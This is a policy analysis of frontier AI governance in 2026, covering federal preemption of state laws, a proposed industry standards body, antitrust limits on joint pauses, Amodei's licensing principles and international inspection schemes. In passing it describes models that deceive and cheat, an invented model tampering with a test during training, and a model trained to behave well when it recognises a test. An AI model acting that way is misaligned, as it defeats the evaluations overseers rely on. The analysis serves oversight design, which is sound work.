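By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding the state frontier AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026, but other important parts of the order had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

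In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no power to override state laws.

The leading proposals in Congress would impose federal duties in exchange for limits on state laws. A draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June would have frozen state rules on AI development. In return, large frontier developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Fines would have reached $1 million per violation per day. The draft combined Illinois's requirement to hire an auditor with California's official approval of auditors. But the auditors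 would have checked companies only against the companies' own safety plans, and both the audits and the freeze would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

The two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan proposed changing this to "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws that protect people better than the federal one. Amodei also wants a federal minimum that states may exceed.

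Trahan's change came after the midterm elections. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They take over in January but will still need some Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both houses. Lau and colleagues expect that the states may move faster than Congress, since Democrats also won full control of six more state governments.

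A federal floor would leave in place some of the differences between state laws that companies complain about. Someone would also have to decide which state laws are more protective than the federal one, which can be hard to judge. For example, a state might require one audit a year and publish most of the report, while the federal law requires two and keeps both reports secret. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so it was unclear who would decide.

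## An industry standards body on the model of Wall Street's

If developers can choose their own verifiers, a strict verifier may lose its clients to a lenient one. Almost all American stockbrokers must belong to the same private regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), so they cannot switch to a more lenient one. In July 2026 the head of Google DeepMind proposed a similar body for frontier AI, and by September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning one.

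### How FINRA works

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, which means that an industry pays for it and that it sets and enforces rules for its members. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. Congress first allowed brokers to form such bodies in 1938, and FINRA took its present form in 2007. Its power comes from four features:

- Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join.
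- Members pay fees that depend on their revenue, staff and trading, so FINRA does not need a budget from Congress.
- FINRA drafts its own rules, but most of them take effect only after the SEC has published them for comment and approved them.
- FINRA inspects its members and can fine, suspend or expel them. Expulsion usually ends a broker's business, because the law requires membership.

FINRA's largest penalty so far came in 2021, when it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, partly for misleading customers. Members can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage called Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought a private body probably could not put a company out of business without the government's involvement.

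An industry that pays its own regulator may also get a lenient one. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, compares the problem to that of the credit-rating agencies before 2008. As a safeguard, FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members, though critics worry that the public members may also acquire conflicts of interest. The record is mixed. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, had served on the board of FINRA's predecessor. Neither its examiners, who inspected his brokerage for years, nor the SEC discovered the fraud. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) concludes that such bodies can play a narrow role in AI but cannot replace public oversight.

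### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his plan on 14 July, two weeks after Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic's models. He told Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that the episode had been "a bit of a wake-up call". As Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes it, the body would work like this:

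1. It chooses a set of benchmarks, and any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as "Frontier-class".
2. The developer hands over such a model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests the model's abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and looks for deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help with tests that concern national security.
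4. At first, developers take part voluntarily. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model has to pass them before its developer can release it in the United States.
5. After the release, the developer and the body work together on any critical weaknesses.

The benchmarks would change regularly, perhaps every three months, and the body would eventually write secret tests so that developers could not train their models on the questions. Benchmarks are a better way to define a frontier model than California's count of training operations, because they measure what the model can do. They would also catch a small model that performed unusually well, if they covered the dangerous ability.

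Hassabis wants the industry to provide most of the standards body's funding and independent experts to make up most of its board. If the danger grew, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

Thirty days is enough to run existing tests but not to create difficult new ones, since AISI's hardest simulated network took five months to build. The body would therefore have to prepare its tests long before it saw the model. The body's tests would also come too late to prevent an accident like the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during the developer's own tests. Hassabis mentions strong internal security only as a practice the body should encourage.

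The least developed part of his plan is the change from voluntary to compulsory testing. He writes that it "could quickly follow" once the tests work, but FINRA can compel brokers to join only because Congress passed a law. A standards body for AI would probably need a similar law.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The government seemed interested at first. Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. But *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) adds that Zuckerberg and Huang had publicly opposed the idea. The White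 House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it did anything more.

The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began their discussions before Amodei's call for a slowdown on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to start by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

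The planned Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting accidents, spell out how developers should keep their existing voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should also test models itself. 李 reports that some members thought CAISI, the government's institute, had too few resources for the job. The group had discussed Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, for a leading position and Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, as a scientific adviser. It had not yet approached everyone on its list.

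| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to join | Nearly all brokers that serve the public | Nobody at first; later, every developer releasing a frontier model in the US | Undecided; probably not Meta or most open-weight developers at first |
| Who pays | Members | Mostly the industry | Not announced |
| Government's role | The SEC approves rules and hears appeals | Federal oversight and help with tests | None |
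| Board | More public members than industry members | Mostly independent experts | Undecided |
| Checks | FINRA's own inspections | Tests before release | Outside tests and certified auditors; its own tests undecided |
| Severest penalty | Expulsion from the business | Eventually, no release in the US | None announced |

The Authority would resemble FINRA mainly in being private and supported by the industry. Unlike FINRA, it would have voluntary membership and no agency to approve its rules. Nobody has explained what would happen to a developer that ignored it, and a developer that was expelled could keep selling its models.

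By early December there was no reliable report that the Authority had opened. The industry did have an older and weaker organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Microsoft and Meta as well as the three planners. It funds safety research and lets members exchange information, but Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that few details of those exchanges are public. Someone who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and politicians sometimes respond to public worry by founding another organisation.

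### The White House Accord

Five days after the report on the Authority, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of the five leading American developers and Nvidia. According to the Associated Press, the accord asks each company for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to supervise safety. Trump also said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord.

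The accord covers more companies than the planned Authority. It includes Meta, although Zuckerberg had rejected a common pace two weeks earlier, and xAI, which got an F for safety in July. But it lets each company set most of its own requirements, so two signatories with very different safeguards could both satisfy their auditors.

The accord is neither a law nor a contract with penalties, so no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. The person he appoints can ask questions, but the accord gives that person no power to fine a company or stop a release.

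A company that signed in public and then ignored its promises would still run some risk. The FTC could argue that it had deceived customers, and shareholders could sue if it had misled them. The government could also pressure it, as it did with Anthropic, though a president can use such pressure against safeguards too.

### The nuclear operators' institute

The most encouraging precedent comes from nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear plant soon joined. The companies feared that another accident at any plant would turn the public against all of them. Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), is named for this shared danger.

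INPO cannot close a plant, but its members have usually done what it asked, partly because of how it inspects them. About every two years, a team that includes engineers from other companies spends around two weeks at a plant and then grades it. The visiting engineers know where problems tend to go unnoticed, and they take good ideas back to their own companies. INPO also told the companies' chief executives the grades at a private meeting, so the head of a badly run plant had to face colleagues who knew he was endangering their business.

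Operators also face financial pressure. The industry's own insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. Federal law requires the owners of all other reactors to contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. A careless operator can therefore cost its competitors money even if their own plants are well run.

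INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and can shut them down. Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much this backing matters. INPO criticised the plant for years, but the owner did little. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the owner bluntly that management was to blame, and the company's two top executives soon left. INPO had understood the problem early, but its advice became hard to ignore only after the NRC acted.

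Safety improved greatly in these years. A typical American reactor had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. The NRC was also tightening its rules, so INPO deserves only part of the credit. Neither INPO nor the NRC noticed in time that acid was eating through the steel lid of the reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. When workers found the damage in 2002, the acid had gone almost all the way through.

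AI developers could copy the practice of visiting engineers fairly easily. An experienced security engineer from Anthropic might well have seen what was wrong with OpenAI's test environment in May 2026. But most electricity companies in 1979 were regional monopolies, so they lost no customers by teaching one another. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and an engineer who inspects a rival's safeguards may also learn how it trains its models.

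AI developers also do not yet suffer from one another's failures to the same degree. OpenAI and its rivals, for example, do not seem to have lost any business over the attack on Hugging Face. Lawmakers could give developers a strong reason to inspect one another by copying the nuclear insurance rule. If the five leading American developers had to share $10 billion of the damage from any one model, each would owe $2 billion for a disaster that a rival had caused. Such a rule would need a law, and so would an American equivalent of the NRC for AI.

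### What rivals may agree on

Rivals who meet to discuss their products risk scrutiny under competition law. The Sherman Act, the main American statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal whatever the justification, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause in AI development could fall into this category.

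Many useful forms of cooperation are much safer. Felstead lists joint safety tests, reports of accidents and near-misses, exchanges of safety methods, shared computing power for safety work, and common technical standards. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. In *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, several experts said American authorities had already said companies may share cybersecurity information.

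The danger grows as promises become firmer. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer should pause and other developers should pause work on similar models until they understand the problem. Felstead considers three versions of the scheme:

- If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also little reason to expect rivals to stop.
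- If each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can tell it to pause, the arrangement is easier to defend. It still lets one company's failed test hold back another company's product.
- If the developers promise one another to pause, a court may find the agreement illegal without considering their reasons.

A pause works best if the developers commit to it, check on one another and punish anyone who cheats. But these features would also help a prosecutor prove that an illegal agreement existed.

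Safety may not be a defence either. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that the engineers could not reopen the question. A court might be more lenient with AI developers, since a catastrophe would hurt people who had bought nothing from them, but they would find out only after years of litigation and could owe triple damages if they lost.

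A law that required every developer to pause at a certain threshold would remove most of this problem, because developers who obey a law are not conspiring. Supervision by an agency can also help, as Wall Street's history shows. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange for making its members cut their direct telephone lines to a Texas broker without giving him a hearing, a decision by the exchange that no agency had the power to review. In 1975 the court allowed the exchange to fix its members' commissions, even though this obviously restrained competition, because the SEC had the power to supervise them. The planned Authority would therefore give up some legal protection, as well as the power to compel anyone, by going ahead without the government.

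### An exemption, and why Ferguson distrusts it

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the three companies did not need one to talk about safety. Both may be right, since Amodei wanted companies to coordinate a slower pace, which goes beyond talking about safety.

An earlier Lawfare article suggested copying the antitrust exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. Another existing law gives weaker protection to joint research projects and standards bodies that notify the government. Courts must weigh the benefits of their work, and defendants who lose pay only actual damages. Neither law was written for agreements to hold products back, so an exemption for a joint pause would have to go further.

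Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for new regulations and an exemption at the same time. The regulations would make it harder for new rivals to enter, and the exemption would let existing companies compete less. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

He also thinks the market works. In Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), he called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and pointed to their almost weekly releases. He was more worried about monopolies in chips, energy and construction. Ferguson sees the frequent releases as a sign of health, but Amodei finds them alarming. Prices and output can't settle the disagreement because they don't measure the harm to outsiders.

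The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of unnamed competition lawyers and scholars, found little support for an antitrust exemption written by Congress. The most common answer was that existing law was adequate, but that the FTC and the Justice Department should explain how they would apply it. The Justice Department can already review a plan in advance and say whether it intends to sue. One respondent warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

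Guidance seems the better answer for accident reports, common tests and visits by a rival's engineers, for which developers need little more than reassurance. It is less suitable for a joint pause because, as Felstead notes, state prosecutors don't have to follow federal policy, and private companies could still sue. Developers who want a common waiting period have good reason to ask for a law instead of an exemption.

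### The case that a standards body would protect its founders

Regulatory capture can happen in good faith. The engineers at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may believe that their own methods are the safest and write them into the standard. A rival with a different method would then have to copy theirs or persuade them that its own was as good.

The costs would also fall more heavily on start-ups, as David Sacks argues. If satisfying the body cost each developer $10 million a year in staff, documents and tests, OpenAI would spend about 0.014% of its annualised revenue, while a start-up that earns $50 million a year would spend 20%. During a 30-day review, OpenAI could keep selling its previous model, but a start-up with no other product and expenses of $5 million a month would lose that sum while it waited.

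A queue would make the wait longer. If ten models arrive together and the body can examine four at a time for 30 days each, the last two developers wait 60 days for the examination to begin and 90 for the result. Skilled testers are scarce, and many work or have worked for the leading developers. *The Federal AI Moat*, published in the opinion newsletter The Dossier, argues that almost all the experts who could staff an independent body come from the companies it would judge or from institutions those companies fund. It calls such regulation a "fence" around the firms already in the lead.

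Makers of open-weight models have the most to lose. An apparently neutral standard might require that attackers be unable to remove a model's safeguards. Almost no open-weight model could pass, because anyone who downloads one can alter it. The rule would ban the open-weight business model, and companies that sell closed models would no longer have to compete with free ones. 李 reports that some people in the industry already fear that the Authority will shut open-weight developers out of writing the standards.

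This has happened in American industry. In 1980 makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring learned that a fire-safety association might approve plastic ones. They recruited more than 200 people to join the association and vote against the change, which failed by four votes. The Supreme Court later let a maker of plastic pipes hold them liable under competition law. The steel companies argued that plastic pipes raised risks of fire and toxic smoke, and an outsider could hardly have told from those arguments alone whether they wanted to protect the public or their sales.

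Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel". He accepts that AI needs rules, but asks who will write them and whose interests they will protect. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

### What supporters can answer

Hassabis's plan would exempt every model below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities. The makers of small custom models, whom Sacks wants to protect, would therefore pay nothing and face no delay.

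The exemption helps a company less if it is catching up, because it would have to meet the full requirements just as its model became good enough to threaten the leaders. The body would decide when that happened. A partial solution is to charge members according to their revenue, as FINRA does. The body could also pay for the tests from common funds and examine models in the order they arrive. It would also help to set a legal deadline after which a developer could release its model if the body had not objected. But the body would need enough staff to meet the deadline, since overworked testers could let a dangerous model through.

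The behaviour of the large companies does not fit the theory of capture perfectly. Meta and Nvidia are among the richest firms in the industry, and both opposed the government's version of the body. If the Authority starts with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic but not Meta, its founders will at first be bound by rules that a powerful rival can ignore. They might accept this to write rules that Meta will have to follow later, but it would be a burdensome way to keep competitors out.

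Whether it is fair to ban the release of an open-weight model depends on what the model can do. If it could help an amateur make a biological weapon, releasing it would be dangerous because anyone can remove its safeguards, and a ban would be justified even if OpenAI gained from it. If the model is merely a cheap competitor, the same ban would be protectionism. The body would have to test what a model can do with its safeguards removed, instead of assuming that all open-weight models are dangerous. Hassabis wants representatives of open-source developers on the board, where they could insist on such tests.

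The critics also disagree about the remedy. Sacks sees capture as a reason for fewer rules. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* argues that an oligopoly already controls the underlying technology, and that rules set in advance would restrain it better than lawsuits afterwards. On this view, leaving the market alone also protects the leading companies, and the public, rather than those companies, should write the rules.

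The Council on Foreign Relations offers a compromise that separates the work a single industry body would combine. AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but only money from outside the industry would fund the people who define "safe" and "tested". The founders' engineers could still advise on the definitions, as brokers do when FINRA drafts a rule, but they would not control them. A maker of open-weight models that thought a definition unfair could complain to someone its rivals did not pay.

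## Central control: a federal licensing agency, an international body or a single project

The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could not stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model. People who want somebody to have that power propose different arrangements. A national agency with a veto would let the companies keep competing but decide what they may train or sell. An international body would set limits across borders and check that countries comply. A single project would replace the companies. Someone can want one of these and fear another. OpenAI's leaders, for example, want common limits on superintelligence but reject a race with a single winner.

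### Amodei's five principles

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. One way to speed them up would be an agency that can act without a new statute each time. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reports that by July Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release outright, as the Federal Aviation Administration must certify a new type of airliner before it carries passengers. Hassabis and Altman also wanted independent tests and a single American-led body, but the three disagreed about how much power the government should have.

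In September Amodei explained why he now wanted to slow down. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of that time. Current models sometimes deceive, cheat and attack, so researchers can now study such behavior. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

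His November essay proposes five principles for a law, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarise:

1. Developers assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as before they release it. They also disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or private testers with a government licence, must test the models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. If the risk is unacceptable, the authorities can block training, internal use or release under a defined procedure.
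3. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, much as large banks admit government supervisors.
4. For 60 to 90 days, a developer may not use a much more capable new model to improve future frontier models. The agency can lengthen the wait, and safety work is exempt.
5. The agency sets levels of capability and the safeguards that each level requires. It can block a model that reaches a level without them.

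The fifth principle goes well beyond Anthropic's own draft bill, under which the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was near. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, likes much of the essay but points out that the draft is the only federal bill Anthropic has promoted. According to Common Dreams, he suggests writing the essay's proposals into a bill and seeing whether Anthropic supports it. That would be a fair and easy test of Amodei's sincerity.

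### One model's path through the scheme

In this invented example, a company wants to train a model called Kestrel. In October the company assesses whether it would notice Kestrel misbehaving and whether thieves could copy the trained parameters. It gives the agency details that would be dangerous to publish. The agency finds the protection against theft too weak, so the company has to switch to better-guarded machines before training starts.

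In January an embedded evaluator reads Kestrel's reasoning and sees that Kestrel has been tampering with a test. She reports this to the agency herself, and the company corrects the training.

Kestrel's training ends on 1 March. After another risk assessment, employees may use it for ordinary work and for finding security flaws. They may not use it to improve its successor until 15 May, after a 75-day wait, but they can still use the previous model for that.

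Meanwhile, licensed testers find that Kestrel without its safeguards could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. This puts it above the agency's limit for biology, so the company has to show that its classifiers block such help. Attackers get past them in 8 of 200 attempts, and the agency refuses the release. After the company repairs the classifiers, all 200 new attempts fail. The true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, because 200 attempts are too few to detect a rare weakness reliably. The agency accepts this, and Kestrel goes on sale on 24 April.

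Customers can therefore use Kestrel three weeks before its developer may use it to build a better model. This makes sense because the wait is meant to prevent runaway self-improvement rather than misuse by customers. But the law would also have to stop a rival from buying access to Kestrel in April and using it for the same forbidden research.

Kestrel's developer has much less freedom than Heron's does under the European rules. The agency sets the limit and can intervene during training and internal use, where the AI Act may not apply.

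### How much would the wait slow progress?

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. The comparison is apt because the wait slows the research that leads to the next model. Suppose that model needs 300 units of research, and researchers complete one unit a day with the old model's help and two with the new model's. Without a wait, they finish in 150 days. If they must wait 75 days to use the new model, they complete 75 units during the wait and the other 225 in the next 112.5 days, for a total of 187.5 days.

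If the new model makes them ten times as fast, the same wait lengthens the work from 30 days to 97.5. In general, where w is the wait in days and k is the factor by which the new model speeds up research, the delay is:

w(1 − 1/k)

The rule is a small burden while AI helps only modestly, and a larger one when runaway self-improvement is near. METR found that AI help is now nearly doubling the speed of improvement at Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

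However, the delay can never be longer than the wait, so a company with extremely fast AI could still produce nearly five generations of models a year. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI is right that the proposed wait would not prevent progress from accelerating dramatically, unless the agency lengthened it.

A developer might also divide one large improvement into several small ones, none of which counts as "much more capable". To prevent this, the agency would have to compare each model with the last one that had completed a wait. Qi's finding that a compulsory delay can lower quality is less of a worry here, because developers could keep making the new model safer during the wait.

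### Who has to prove what?

thezvi supports required risk reports, tests and evaluators but doubts that they would have enough teeth. Somebody would still have to decide whether a company's report was good enough.

Karpf raises a similar problem with embedded evaluators. Supervisors have influence inside a bank because the state sends them and can fine the bank. He notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at about $400,000 a year, and predicts that an evaluator who earns a fifth of that will eventually apply for one. He wrote this in September, when Anthropic was inviting evaluators voluntarily. The November proposal answers part of the objection, because the law would require evaluators and the government could send its own, but the difference in pay would remain. American banking law partly addresses this problem by barring many senior examiners from working for a bank they examined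 until a year after they leave the regulator.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue, as a more basic criticism, that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so approving models one by one would give companies official approval to continue dangerous development. AISI's record lends this some support, since it expected no model released in 2026 to break into its hardest test network, and two did.

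How much this ignorance matters depends on who has the burden of proof. Uncertainty helps the company if the agency must show that a model is dangerous before blocking it, but tends to cause delay if the company must show that its model is safe to get a licence. Amodei's fifth principle comes close to licensing for the most capable models, because they would need specified safeguards even if no disaster were imminent. But Diario TI notes that he proposes no concrete values, and a lenient threshold would leave most of the power unused.

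The agency could also abuse its power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, complains in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not how to align the officials who hold the kill switch. Lutnick's unexplained June order shows that the danger is real. It also shows that officials can switch off a model without a licensing law, so a law requiring written reasons and allowing a quick appeal might restrain them more than the present system does.

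### An inspectorate like the nuclear one

A national agency can't stop a foreign developer. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, all then at OpenAI, suggested something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most powerful AI projects. This body would inspect the projects, require audits and restrict how they use their systems.

The IAEA's inspectors measure nuclear material, put seals on containers and install cameras. The agency can report a violation to the United Nations Security Council, but it cannot punish a country itself. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting the sites it had declared.

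AI is harder to inspect than nuclear material in one important way. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and inspectors can notice when that much is missing. A thief can copy a model's parameters without removing the original. However, training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and few companies can make the chips.

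Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement based on this. A coalition led by the United States and China would stop dangerous advances while leaving people free to use today's safe applications. The agreement would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. Anyone who owned chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The agreement would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence, but this ban would be much harder to enforce.

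Inspectors could check how chips are used without watching every calculation. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally record a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer later gives inspectors a record of the training, and the inspectors repeat a small part of that training. If the result does not match the snapshot, the developer probably trained something other than what it reported.

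| Promise | How inspectors could check it | How a developer might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| No training above a limit | Chip sales records, satellite images, electricity use, snapshots | Spread the work over many small sites, or find methods that need less computing power |
| Safeguards on released models | Test the models | Train a model to behave well when it recognises a test |
| No new model in research during the wait | Embedded evaluators and usage records | Run a copy on machines outside the monitored system |
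| No research towards superintelligence | Interviews and protected whistleblowers | Work in a small, secret team |

Limits on training are the most promising place to start, although a limit that is safe today may be too high once someone finds a more efficient training method. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways to verify limits before the two countries agree on them. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI developers asked the US government to build the capacity for an internationally coordinated slowdown.

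Neither the American nor the Chinese government has agreed to slow down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump replied to Amodei's September essay by saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to exclude China from the governance of AI. Amodei had proposed that democracies coordinate among themselves and then approach authoritarian governments. Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that a body with wider membership should certify the most dangerous systems, and that the UN General Assembly should start work on verification before the next big advance. Such a body would have more legitimacy, but it could hardly inspect an American or Chinese laboratory without that country's consent.

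### Middle powers and the Manchester Compact

Other countries can instead set conditions for access to their markets. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and EU members. Developers selling there would have to pass common tests before release and submit to independent audits. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed closer coordination and an international AI agency.

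The European Union already sets such conditions for its own market, and a larger group of countries would be harder to abandon or threaten with tariffs. But controlling sales gives a country little influence over models that a company uses only internally. A developer could follow every sales rule in India and Japan and still let an unreleased model build its successor in California.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, is also trying to involve the big powers. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. He cited a letter in which AISI stressed its uncertainty but found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be enough for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

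Burnham wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" while Britain holds the presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails: people must be able to see when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks and incidents, independent experts must be able to check them, and AI must serve the public rather than criminals. AISI is to publish details of possible standards before the G20 meets in Miami. So far the guardrails are only aims, with no thresholds or penalties.

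The compact would need both Washington and Beijing to agree, and a person familiar with the British discussions told Politico that it may have to begin as a "coalition of the willing", the Greek news site Enikos reports. The leaders are not due to meet in Manchester until November 2027. In September 2026, Amodei forecast that a swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, a period that ends two months before the summit. Burnham accepts that the world can't wait for the summit, but his government will seek an international agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In the meantime, Britain could give AISI a legal right to test models, which would also give Burnham something concrete to offer other countries.

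### A limit on how intelligent models become

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on the day Burnham spoke. It calls for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if nobody could understand it. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before going past each limit.

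They suggest measuring intelligence mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the n pieces of text that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

For example, if the model assigns probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two pieces, its perplexity is 4, the same as if there had been four equally likely possibilities each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

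Perplexity can keep improving after models have reached full marks on an ordinary exam. But regulators could compare two companies' figures only if both used the same text and split it into comparable units, and a developer could cheat by training on that text. Training a model to act as an agent may make it far more dangerous without improving its predictions. These limits justify using other tests alongside perplexity, as OpenAI would.

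At the first limit, developers would mainly have to show that people can monitor the model. OpenAI admits that monitoring has become harder as models have grown more capable. It also complains that it paused work in September, at a real competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether others followed comparable standards. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI had asked for linked national and international standards under American leadership. Its plan still needs somebody with the authority to tell a developer that it has reached the limit.

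### One project in place of many

*Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes the most complete form of central control. Member states would fund one highly secure institution to develop advanced AI, share its benefits, and prohibit everyone else from developing such systems. Companies could still make narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans. The paper does not address how countries would agree to the prohibition or enforce it, which is the hardest part.

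The American call for a Manhattan Project had almost the opposite purpose. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to fund a programme for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multi-year contracts with leading AI and cloud companies and give the supplies they needed the highest defence priority. A single army general ran the original Manhattan Project, but the commission's plan could have left several companies still racing one another, now with public money.

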